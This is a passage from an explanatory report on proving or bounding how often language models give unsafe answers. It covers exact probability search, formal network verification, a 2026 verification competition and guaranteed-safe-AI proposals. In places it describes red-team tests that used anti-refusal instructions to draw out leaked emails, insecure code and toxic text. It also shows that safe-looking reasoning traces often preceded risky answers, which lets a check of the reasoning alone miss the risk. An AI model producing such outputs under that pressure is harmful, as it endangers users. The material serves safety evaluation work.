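When the dose assistant picks its tokens at random, asking it the same question many times shows only the answers that happen to come up. A verifier who can read the model's next-token probabilities can also calculate how likely the other answers are. The probability of a whole response *t*₁ … *t*ₙ is the product

P(*t*₁ | prompt) × P(*t*₂ | prompt, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | prompt, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

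The exact chance that the model answers this prompt unsafely is the sum of these products over all unsafe responses. There are too many responses to list, but the verifier can list the most likely ones and bound how much the rest could add to the sum. The bounds are certain because no step depends on a random sample.

### How BEAVER searches the responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that does this. It builds a tree of partial responses, starting from the empty text, and repeats three steps.

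1. Pick the most probable text that is still unresolved.
2. If the text is unfinished, run the model on it once to get the probability of every next token, and add each extended text to the tree.
3. If the text is a complete response, have the judge decide whether it is safe. The judge must be a program that always gives the same verdict on the same response.

The search ends when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on model runs. The lower bound on the chance of an unsafe response is the total probability of the responses judged unsafe. The upper bound adds the probability of every unresolved text, since they might all lead to unsafe responses.

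Suppose a toy assistant replies with a three-digit number of milligrams, one digit per token, and the limit is 300 mg. The first digit is 3 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25. The table shows the search with a tolerance of 0.1.

| Step | Text | Probability | Action | Bounds on the chance of an unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | Extend to 3 (0.75) and 2 (0.25) | 0 to 1 |
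| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | Extend to 30 (0.60) and 35 (0.15) | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.60 | Extend to 300 (0.54) and 305 (0.06) | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.54 | Judge: safe | 0 to 0.46 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | Extend to 28 (0.20) and 25 (0.05) | 0 to 0.46 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.20 | Extend to 280 (0.20) | 0 to 0.46 |
| 7 | 280 | 0.20 | Judge: safe | 0 to 0.26 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.15 | Extend to 350 (0.15) | 0 to 0.26 |
| 9 | 350 | 0.15 | Judge: unsafe | 0.15 to 0.26 |

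The search takes six runs of the model. It leaves 305 and 25 unresolved, and their probabilities add up to the remaining gap of 0.11. The true chance is 0.21, because 305 mg is also over the limit. The verifier could have stopped the search at any step and still had correct bounds. It could also have skipped one run, because every three-digit number starting with 35 is over the limit. BEAVER uses this shortcut for rules under which later tokens can't undo a violation.

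Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so every method has to extend all unfinished texts with a probability above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those. But a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small gap. A thousand unresolved texts with a probability of 0.0005 each leave a gap of 0.5.

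### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks: revealing email addresses, writing insecure code and continuing toxic text. The prompts included instructions meant to keep the model from refusing. They capped responses at 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two, and counted a response that reached the cap as complete, so the guarantee doesn't cover violations that would appear after the cap.

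A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%, safe if it was at most 10%, and open if the bounds allowed either. Checking a prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity. The table compares how many prompts BEAVER and a verifier that samples responses each certified as risky, with the same maximum of 2,500 model runs per prompt.

| Model | Insecure code: BEAVER | Insecure code: sampling | Toxicity: BEAVER | Toxicity: sampling |
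|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 95 | 281 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 80 | 262 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 95 | 93 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 130 | 279 | 34 |

The fifth model, Qwen3-4B, had 54 risky prompts for toxicity and 103 for code. The number of risky prompts a model had on one task was therefore a poor predictor of the number it had on another.

The 300 prompts were drawn at random from a defined set, so a Clopper–Pearson interval extends the result to the whole set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts in the set are risky for each model. Sampling is the only source of statistical uncertainty, because the certificate for each prompt is exact.

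### The comparison with sampling

The large difference on toxicity arises mostly because the sampling verifier adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it has seen and ignores how often violations occur. A 32-token continuation can take so many forms that each has a tiny probability. On Gemma's toxicity prompts, the sampled responses accounted for less than 7% of the total probability on average. Even if all of them had been toxic, their probabilities would rarely have added up to 10%.

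An ordinary confidence interval uses the frequency of violations instead. At 32 tokens per response, 2,500 model runs produce about 78 responses. If 20 of them are violations, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 16% to 37%, so the prompt is clearly risky. If the true rate were 10%, the probability of 20 or more violations would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the result remains significant after a union bound over all 300 prompts.

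Many of the toxicity prompts needed even less evidence. BEAVER's bounds show that, on average, at least 68% of Gemma's responses to the toxicity prompts were toxic. Four violations in ten responses are enough to reject a violation rate of 10% at 95% confidence, and ten responses take at most 320 runs, while BEAVER used 595 on average. The comparison in the table therefore shows that BEAVER beats another method whose bounds are also certain, but not that it finds more of the risky prompts than ordinary testing would.

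BEAVER has an advantage over the sampling verifier when responses are short and the model keeps repeating a few of them. For email addresses, BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 runs per prompt and left an average gap of at most 4.3 percentage points. The sampling verifier reached nearly the same verdicts, but it needed 13 times as many runs because it kept drawing the same addresses.

### Getting down to 1 in 1,000

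A 10% threshold is a hundred times the hospital's limit. To show that one question has at most a 0.1% chance of an unsafe answer, BEAVER must resolve at least 99.9% of the probability as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how the gap shrinks for Qwen3-4B.

| Tolerance | Insecure code: average gap | Insecure code: model runs | Toxicity: average gap | Toxicity: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
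| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

On code, each tenfold cut in the tolerance took about five times as many runs and reduced the gap by less than 40%. If that trend continued, bringing the average gap down to 0.001 would take hundreds of billions of runs. Sampling 2,995 clean responses of 32 tokens takes about 96,000 runs, so ordinary testing needs far fewer runs here if 95% confidence is enough.

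The main experiments also dropped unlikely tokens to save time. BEAVER keeps the bounds correct by counting the dropped tokens' probability as unresolved. That probability was 2.4% of the total on code and 1.8% on toxicity, and either share alone is larger than the hospital's whole allowance.

The hospital can narrow the gap by changing how the assistant chooses tokens. With a lower temperature, only the 20 most likely tokens allowed at each step, and other restrictions, the average gap on code fell to 0.011 after 305 runs. When the model always picked the most likely token, only one response was possible, so there was no gap. These bounds apply only if the deployed assistant uses the same settings. Short answers such as "280 mg" would also help.

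If the bounds are tight enough, the hospital can combine them with random sampling of questions. Suppose it draws 5,990 questions and shows for each that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most 0.05%. The zero-failure rule then gives 95% confidence that at most 0.05% of all questions have a higher chance of an unsafe answer. Even if those questions always get unsafe answers, the total failure rate is at most 0.05% + 0.05% = 0.1%.

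This takes twice as many questions as the ordinary test with one answer per question, but the hospital also learns that nearly every individual question has a low risk.

### Bounds that can only show danger

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful responses. The probabilities of the harmful responses they find can't add up to more than the true chance of harm, so their sum is a guaranteed lower bound. The method gives no upper bound, so it can certify a prompt as risky but never as safe.

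Its search prioritizes probable texts that produce internal values in the network similar to those produced by known harmful responses. It therefore needs access to the internals as well as the token probabilities. The guarantee holds even if this similarity predicts harm poorly, because the search would then only find fewer harmful responses.

The method can find harm that ordinary sampling misses. For one request to Llama-3.2-3B, a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million, while ordinary sampling found no violations. But the bound can also be far too low to measure the risk. When asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, Llama-3.1-8B gave a forbidden answer in 10% of ordinary samples under one setting, for a Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 2.7%. The method's lower bound, which holds with certainty, was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. With a bound this small, the method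 proves that a harmful response exists and gives the developer an example, but it provides almost no information about how often users will see one.

In a later version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of this method on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma's toxicity prompts, BEAVER certified 47 as risky and the one-sided method certified 20. On code, the counts were 18 and 13.

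### Why long responses are harder

The number of plausible responses multiplies with each token. Suppose every token is an even choice between two words. After ten tokens there are 1,024 possible texts, each with a probability just below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop at this point, after 1,023 runs. The bounds would still be 0 and 1 unless the judge could already reject some of the unfinished texts.

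Real models usually favour a few tokens, but the tree of possible continuations still grows quickly with length. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built trees for continuations of "The player won because". At each step they kept the most likely tokens until these covered 80% of the probability, up to 15 tokens. For five-token continuations, the tree had about 17,000 nodes for Gemma-2B and 255,000 for Mistral-7B. Building and checking the larger tree took 13 hours.

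Discarding unlikely tokens limits the growth in the number of possible responses but loses probability at every step. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that keeping a share α of the probability at each token guarantees keeping only αᴸ of the total after *L* tokens. Keeping 99% each time guarantees about 72% after 32 tokens, but only 0.004% after 1,000.

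A verifier therefore cannot compute exact bounds on everything a reasoning model writes when the model produces a thousand tokens before its answer. The verifier can instead sample the written reasoning and bound only the short answer that follows. This bound is certain for the sampled reasoning, but a claim about the model in general is again statistical.

### When the reasoning looks safe and the answer is not

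Wadhwa and colleagues used this approach to compare written reasoning with answers. For each of ten prompts per task, they sampled 50 chains of thought from each of two reasoning models. They then bounded the chance that the answer after each chain would break the rule.

| Model | Chains whose drafted code was safe | Of these, answer certified risky | Chains that decided to refuse toxic requests | Of these, answer certified risky |
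|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49 | 11 (22%) | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 164 | 80 (49%) | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |

Someone who approved the code by reading only the reasoning would have missed the risk in 22% and 49% of these cases. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the drafted code passed the check because it stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer went on to write that line. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the models drafted a safe solution and then abandoned it.

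Similarly, the dose assistant's reasoning might contain no mistake and end with "15 mg per kg times 20 kg is 300 mg", but its answer might add "repeat after an hour", which could be dangerous. The hospital therefore has to judge the answer itself, however good the reasoning looks.

The percentages are less informative about the two models in general, because all the chains for a task came from only ten prompts. The outcome also varied between chains for the same prompt, so checking one chain per prompt can easily give the wrong impression. With the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten code prompts led to risky answers after some chains and safe ones after others.

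### What an API user can see

Most companies that use a language model reach it through an API, a connection to the provider's computers, and most APIs don't return token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Only 23% of the connections they could reach returned any token probabilities, and those covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports a documented maximum of 20 for OpenAI and Google.

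A list of only 20 tokens doesn't by itself prevent the verifier from computing bounds that hold with certainty, because it can count the missing probability as unresolved. After dropping unlikely tokens, BEAVER kept an average of only 4.5 to 6.4 tokens per step on code and toxicity tasks. The missing probability matters much more when the limit on the chance of a bad response is as low as 0.1%. The verifier must also be able to make the model continue any partial response, which a chat service may not allow.

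The probabilities can change between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues saw this when they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks. Wadhwa and colleagues used their own servers and still got different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts when they repeated a run. The bounds are certain for the probabilities that the verifier read, but the next user may get slightly different ones. A hospital that wants such a certificate would do best to run an open-weight model on its own computers, fix the software and settings, and leave a margin for the remaining variation.

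## Proving properties from the weights

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has the model's weights as well as its token probabilities. A verifier can use the weights to follow a whole region of inputs through the network at once. A successful proof holds with certainty for every input in the region, including those that nobody tried.

The task is to prove that every input in the region meets a condition. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the condition. If they can show that none exists, they have proved the property.

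Suppose the dose calculator inside the assistant is a small neural network that takes a child's body weight as input. The region could be every body weight from 10 to 30 kg, and the condition could be that the dose stays within the table's limit. To prove that the condition holds across the region, someone who can only query the calculator has to assume a limit on how fast its output changes, but someone with the network's weights doesn't need that assumption.

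### Interval bounds

Each unit in a simple network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant. It then usually applies the function ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which turns negative numbers into zero.

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer lie between *l* and *u*, its sums lie between

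*W*⁺*l* + *W*⁻*u* + *b* and *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *b*,

where *W*⁺ contains the positive weights, *W*⁻ the negative ones and *b* the constants.

These bounds are sound, but they can be much too wide because an interval doesn't record how one value depends on another. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next computes *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie in [−2, 2], so the interval method puts *z* in [−4, 4]. But *z* equals 2*x*₁, so it must lie in [−2, 2]. For *z* to reach 4, *y*₁ and *y*₂ would both have to be 2, which would require *x*₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

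### Linear bounds

A method called CROWN avoids this error by bounding each output with linear expressions in the original inputs. In the example, the two *x*₂ terms cancel, and CROWN gets the exact range, [−2, 2].

ReLU is not linear, so CROWN has to approximate it. If a unit's input *x* is always positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if *x* is always negative, the result is zero. If *x* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, CROWN uses two straight lines:

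λ*x* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the calculator adds a correction to the basic dose for a child of *w* kg, equal to

10 × ReLU(*w* − 20) − 20 × ReLU(*w* − 25) mg.

The correction is zero up to 20 kg, rises to 50 mg at 25 kg and falls back to zero at 30 kg. The hospital wants a proof that it never exceeds 60 mg. With intervals, the first ReLU is at most 10 and the second at least 0, so the proven limit is 100 mg. With linear bounds, the correction is at most

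5(*w* − 10) − 20λ(*w* − 25).

If λ is 0, this reaches 100 mg at 30 kg. If λ is 1/4, *w* cancels out and the limit is 75 mg for every weight. A refinement called α-CROWN automatically searches for a good slope for each uncertain ReLU, but no value of λ gives a limit below 75 mg here, so the answer to the hospital's question is still "unknown".

### Branch and bound

The verifier can do better by splitting the problem at 20 kg, where the input to the first ReLU changes sign. Below 20 kg, both ReLUs are zero and so is the correction. From 20 kg up, the first ReLU is exactly *w* − 20, and with λ = 1/2 the limit becomes

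10(*w* − 20) − 10(*w* − 25) = 50 mg.

The output is below 60 mg in both cases, which proves the property. If one case had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again. This procedure, called branch and bound, is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear within any case where the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed.

The number of cases can double with each uncertain ReLU, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, good linear bounds settle many cases before the verifier has to split them further. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, includes each split's condition in its linear bounds and processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

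### How hard the worst case is

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets them all. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the unit ReLU(*B* − *A* − *C*) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so it also computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input *x*, which is zero only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1. One output adds up the failed conditions and another adds up these values. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists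 could solve every such puzzle quickly.

This result describes the worst case, and many actual networks are easier to verify. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

Some results are more discouraging for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. It also cites results that a transformer with a scratchpad for intermediate steps can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem about arbitrary programs would apply to it.

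These results don't apply directly to deployed models, because their input length and numerical precision are limited. In principle, a verifier could run such a model on every input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test. The verifier has to use the network's structure to rule out most of them without running the model on each one, and for some networks there may be no quick way to do so.

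### What the 2026 competition proved

The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a region of inputs, a condition and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

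The table shows its results on five of the 24 sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys a rule for a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large photo classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Small changes to some or all pixels don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
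| Small-image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the image don't change the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | The verdict is the same throughout a box around a sentence and its rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved. The original proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

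The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems, since the sentence classifiers alone account for almost a third of the track. By contrast, the vision-transformer result of 123 out of 200 understates how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images, because the set's organisers removed images that a simple linear method could already verify.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the functions a network uses and the size of the input region, as well as on the size of the network. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on 77 problems with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use functions that are harder to bound than ReLU, and some of the problems for the large network allow changes to only a single pixel.

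SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows what branch and bound adds. It searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits a problem into cases. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved on a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of 139 on the aircraft networks.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the hospital's problem, since one of the two datasets is about harmful advice from medical chatbots. A separate language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, which the small classifier then judges. For the benchmark, each sentence was reworded in several ways, and the smallest possible box was drawn around the embeddings of all the versions.

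A proof therefore covers every point in the box, but not a new rewording whose embedding falls outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. Neither result covers mistakes by the model that produces the embeddings, which is far larger than the classifier.

### The accuracy paid for provability

Verifiers work best on networks trained to be easy to verify, but this training usually makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way.

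| Images | Largest change to each pixel value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and proved stable | Proof timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, and classifiers trained in the ordinary way label well over 90% of its images correctly. To prove that the answer doesn't change when every pixel value moves by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, a developer has to accept a classifier that gets 43% of unaltered images wrong. Even then, the proof succeeds for only about a third of the images. Randomised smoothing also struggles with changes to every pixel, so neither method can provide this guarantee without a serious drawback.

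The results for the two networks at 2/255 show a limit of the verifier. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN also ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. If all the unfinished cases were stable, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A developer who chose by certified accuracy might pick the less robust network because it is easier to analyse.

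A verifiable network that often gives the wrong dose is useless to a hospital. Requiring a proof that the dose never exceeds the limit may reduce accuracy less than requiring a proof that the answer never changes, because the first requirement still allows any dose up to the limit.

### Verifiers that get it wrong

A proof from a verifier is only as reliable as the verifier's code. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer, on a set of problems that its own team had designed to catch such mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, a new entry, gave 955.

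Many of these errors wouldn't have led anyone to trust a false proof. The organisers also count a tool as incorrect if it reports a counterexample but supplies no valid one, and Agate's developer attributes its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A tool loses 150 points for each incorrect answer and gains 10 for each correct one, so developers have a strong reason to make their tools answer "unknown" when a result is uncertain.

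False proofs are harder to detect. In most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can reject a claimed proof only if some other tool produces a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the counterexample, the false proof earns full points. The recorded number of incorrect answers is therefore a lower limit on the actual number.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the benchmark's creators had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a broken tool that always answered "proved" would probably have scored 200 too. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems, and on the CIFAR-100 classifiers it proved only 35 properties to the winner's 127. The score therefore can't establish whether ACT's transformer result is a real advance.

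Some tools don't aim for certainty. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted 204 of them, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to check how a tool reached its answer.

Many verifiers ignore rounding, which causes further problems. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the rules, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 they required an exact counterexample before penalising a claimed proof. Even so, the result for a case very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

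In the longer term, the organisers aim to require tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. A small proof checker is much easier to get right than a fast verifier with thousands of lines of GPU code.

### Running out of memory

On larger networks, verifiers often run out of memory before they run out of time. To compute linear bounds, they must store a matrix of coefficients for each layer as well as the weights, and standard tools keep all of this on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 gigabytes. At the same precision, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter language model would take 280 gigabytes before the verifier calculated any bounds.

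They tested two ways of sharing the work between two GPUs. The first splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one very wide layer, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But for deeper networks, their program had to fall back on intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. The final bounds were still sound, but those for a six-layer network were probably useless because they moved by as much as 792, compared with less than a millionth for a two-layer network.

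The second way splits only the storage of the weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. This method completed a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers.

Sharing the weights doesn't solve the memory problem for branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that this method uses most of its memory to store the adjustable slopes for the uncertain units. Proofs for much larger networks will need a way to share or shrink those slopes too.

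### Attempts on language models

Attention, a step in a transformer, multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Bounding a product of two uncertain numbers is harder than bounding a sum. If *q* and *k* both lie between 0 and 1, then *qk* is at most *q* and at most *k*. When *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.1, the first bound is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, while the true product is 0.09. A verifier that always uses the first bound will often greatly overestimate the product.

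Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two limits. The smaller of *q* and *k* equals

*q* − ReLU(*q* − *k*),

so the verifier can reuse the methods it already has for ReLU. They tested this on ten classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. In each of 1,400 tasks, the region allowed the embeddings of chosen words to move by up to a distance ε, and part of the aim was to find the largest ε with a proof. Bounds were clearly tighter than those of the previous best method on most tasks, though they took longer to compute. These models only classify text and don't write any. *ZonoGPT*, by Hai Duong and colleagues (September 2026), is a step towards verifying large GPT models, which do.

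Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a verifier to parts of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They study add-on networks that researchers use to interpret a language model. One type, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the model's internal values as a short list of features that a person can label, then reconstructs the original values from that list. The verifier proves an upper limit on the reconstruction error over a region.

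Ladner and Althoff defined the region by rewording a sentence in several ways, recording the model's internal values at one word, and taking the smallest box that contained them all. Each run gives a proven limit on the error, so there is no pass rate to report. For the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median limit was 0.225 when one word was replaced by a synonym. Deliberate attacks reached a median error of 0.055, so the typical worst case lies between those two figures. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the median limit rose to 1.9.

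The verifier analyses the add-on for Llama and not Llama itself, so Llama's size doesn't show how large a network was verified. The add-on has only one hidden layer, but its roughly 540 million weights make it larger than any network in the competition. The published proofs for the Gemma and Qwen models are also about the add-ons. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is the only model for which Ladner and Althoff also report proofs that compare an add-on with one of the model's own layers. None of these proofs places a limit on what a model will write.

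The proven limits also grow quickly with the size of the region. For one layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff let every internal value vary by the same amount. When they increased that amount tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, the median limit on the error rose almost thirtyfold, from 11 to 320.

Verifying a whole model would require linking the proofs for its separate blocks of layers. Ladner and Althoff propose proving that each block's outputs always stay inside the region already verified for the next block. The regions they can verify are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at the sixth layer of GPT-2. They suggest training the model to be easier to verify, which may again reduce accuracy.

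Another approach is to replace the transformer with something simpler. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) approximates a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states and attaches a number to each move. Established algorithms can compare and analyse such machines.

The first step rewrites attention as a running calculation that reads one token at a time. The published proof divides by the total attention weight twice, but leaving out the second division corrects the result. The calculation also needs the last token before it starts, so a full version would have to keep a separate total for every possible last token.

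The second step is harder to scale because it builds a table with one row for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table needs 2.5 billion rows to cover texts of two tokens.

Jiang and colleagues use small programs in the language C-RASP, which can express many of the tasks that transformers learn well. One example checks whether the brackets in a text match by counting the opening and closing brackets so far. Their tools learned and verified such programs in at most 300 seconds per task. The proofs hold for texts of any length, but only for the program. Applying a proof to a trained transformer would require showing that the transformer and the program always give the same answer, and existing translations work only for idealised transformers.

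### A formula for "harmful"

A verifier needs a formula to check, however large a network it can handle. All the properties in the competition are mathematical conditions on numbers, such as "the score for this label is the highest". The hospital's rule fits this form if the assistant outputs the dose as a number, so the obstacle there is the size of the model. A rule such as "never give harmful advice" faces a second obstacle that faster computers won't remove, because nobody has a formula for "harmful". The same words may be harmless to a pharmacist and dangerous to a confused patient, and the harm may depend on what the reader does next.

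One possible solution is to let a second network define the property. A set of problems in the competition does this for networks that generate pictures of a road with a car at a requested distance. There is no formula for "this picture shows a car 20 metres away", so the benchmark adds a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. Of the 21 problems, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 8 and found counterexamples in 12.

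A proof of this kind guarantees a property of the estimate, which may not match the picture. Similarly, a hospital could attach a network that scores its assistant's answers for harm and prove that the score always stays low, but the assistant might still give harmful answers that the scoring network fails to recognise. Such mistakes affect a proof just as they affect a statistical test, and they may be harder to notice because a proof looks more certain.

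The region also needs a formula, which is easy to write for "every weight from 10 to 30 kg" but does not exist for "every question a nurse might ask". A box around a sentence's embedding leaves out some rewordings of the sentence and includes points that match no sentence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems around proofs from the start, instead of trying to verify finished ones. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

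- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The hospital's program for checking each dose already does this on a very small scale, with the dosing table as its world model, the limit as its specification and a comparison as its proof.

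Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. Dickson argued that the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, involve biology that nobody can model well enough. Even a good model would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and someone would have to keep inspecting the real system to confirm that it still matched the model. Dickson also doubted that AI would speed up this work in time.

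Supporters of the programme reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. A dosing table doesn't simulate how a child's body processes a drug, but it can set the limit low enough to allow for differences between children. Supporters also suggest proving narrower claims at points where people can control what happens. For example, a developer could prove that a DNA-making machine produces only sequences from an approved list, instead of modelling how a disease spreads.

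These replies show how to get useful guarantees, but part of Dickson's objection still stands. A proof can't establish that the dosing limits are low enough or that the approved sequences are harmless, so someone still has to establish both by experiment. For a system that acts in many unfamiliar situations, there may be no list or table to rely on.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned the stability of a controller for a small drone. A neural network modelled how the drone moves, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. This is a small example of the programme's design, with a world model, a specification and a verifier. It also has the weakness that Dickson described, because the proofs apply to the simulated drone and don't account for any difference between it and a real one.

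The other result counts against Dickson's doubt about help from AI. Vibecheck, the tool that came second, solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, and it beat tools that research groups had been improving for years. AI systems have also written very long Lean proofs and a verified proof checker. Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, but this doesn't make it easier to measure how a real drone flies or how much of a drug a child can tolerate.

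## Using an account of the internals to get cheaper bounds

General verifiers analyse every network the same way, whatever it has learned to compute. Someone who understands how a particular network reaches its answers can sometimes write a much shorter proof about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for this kind of understanding.

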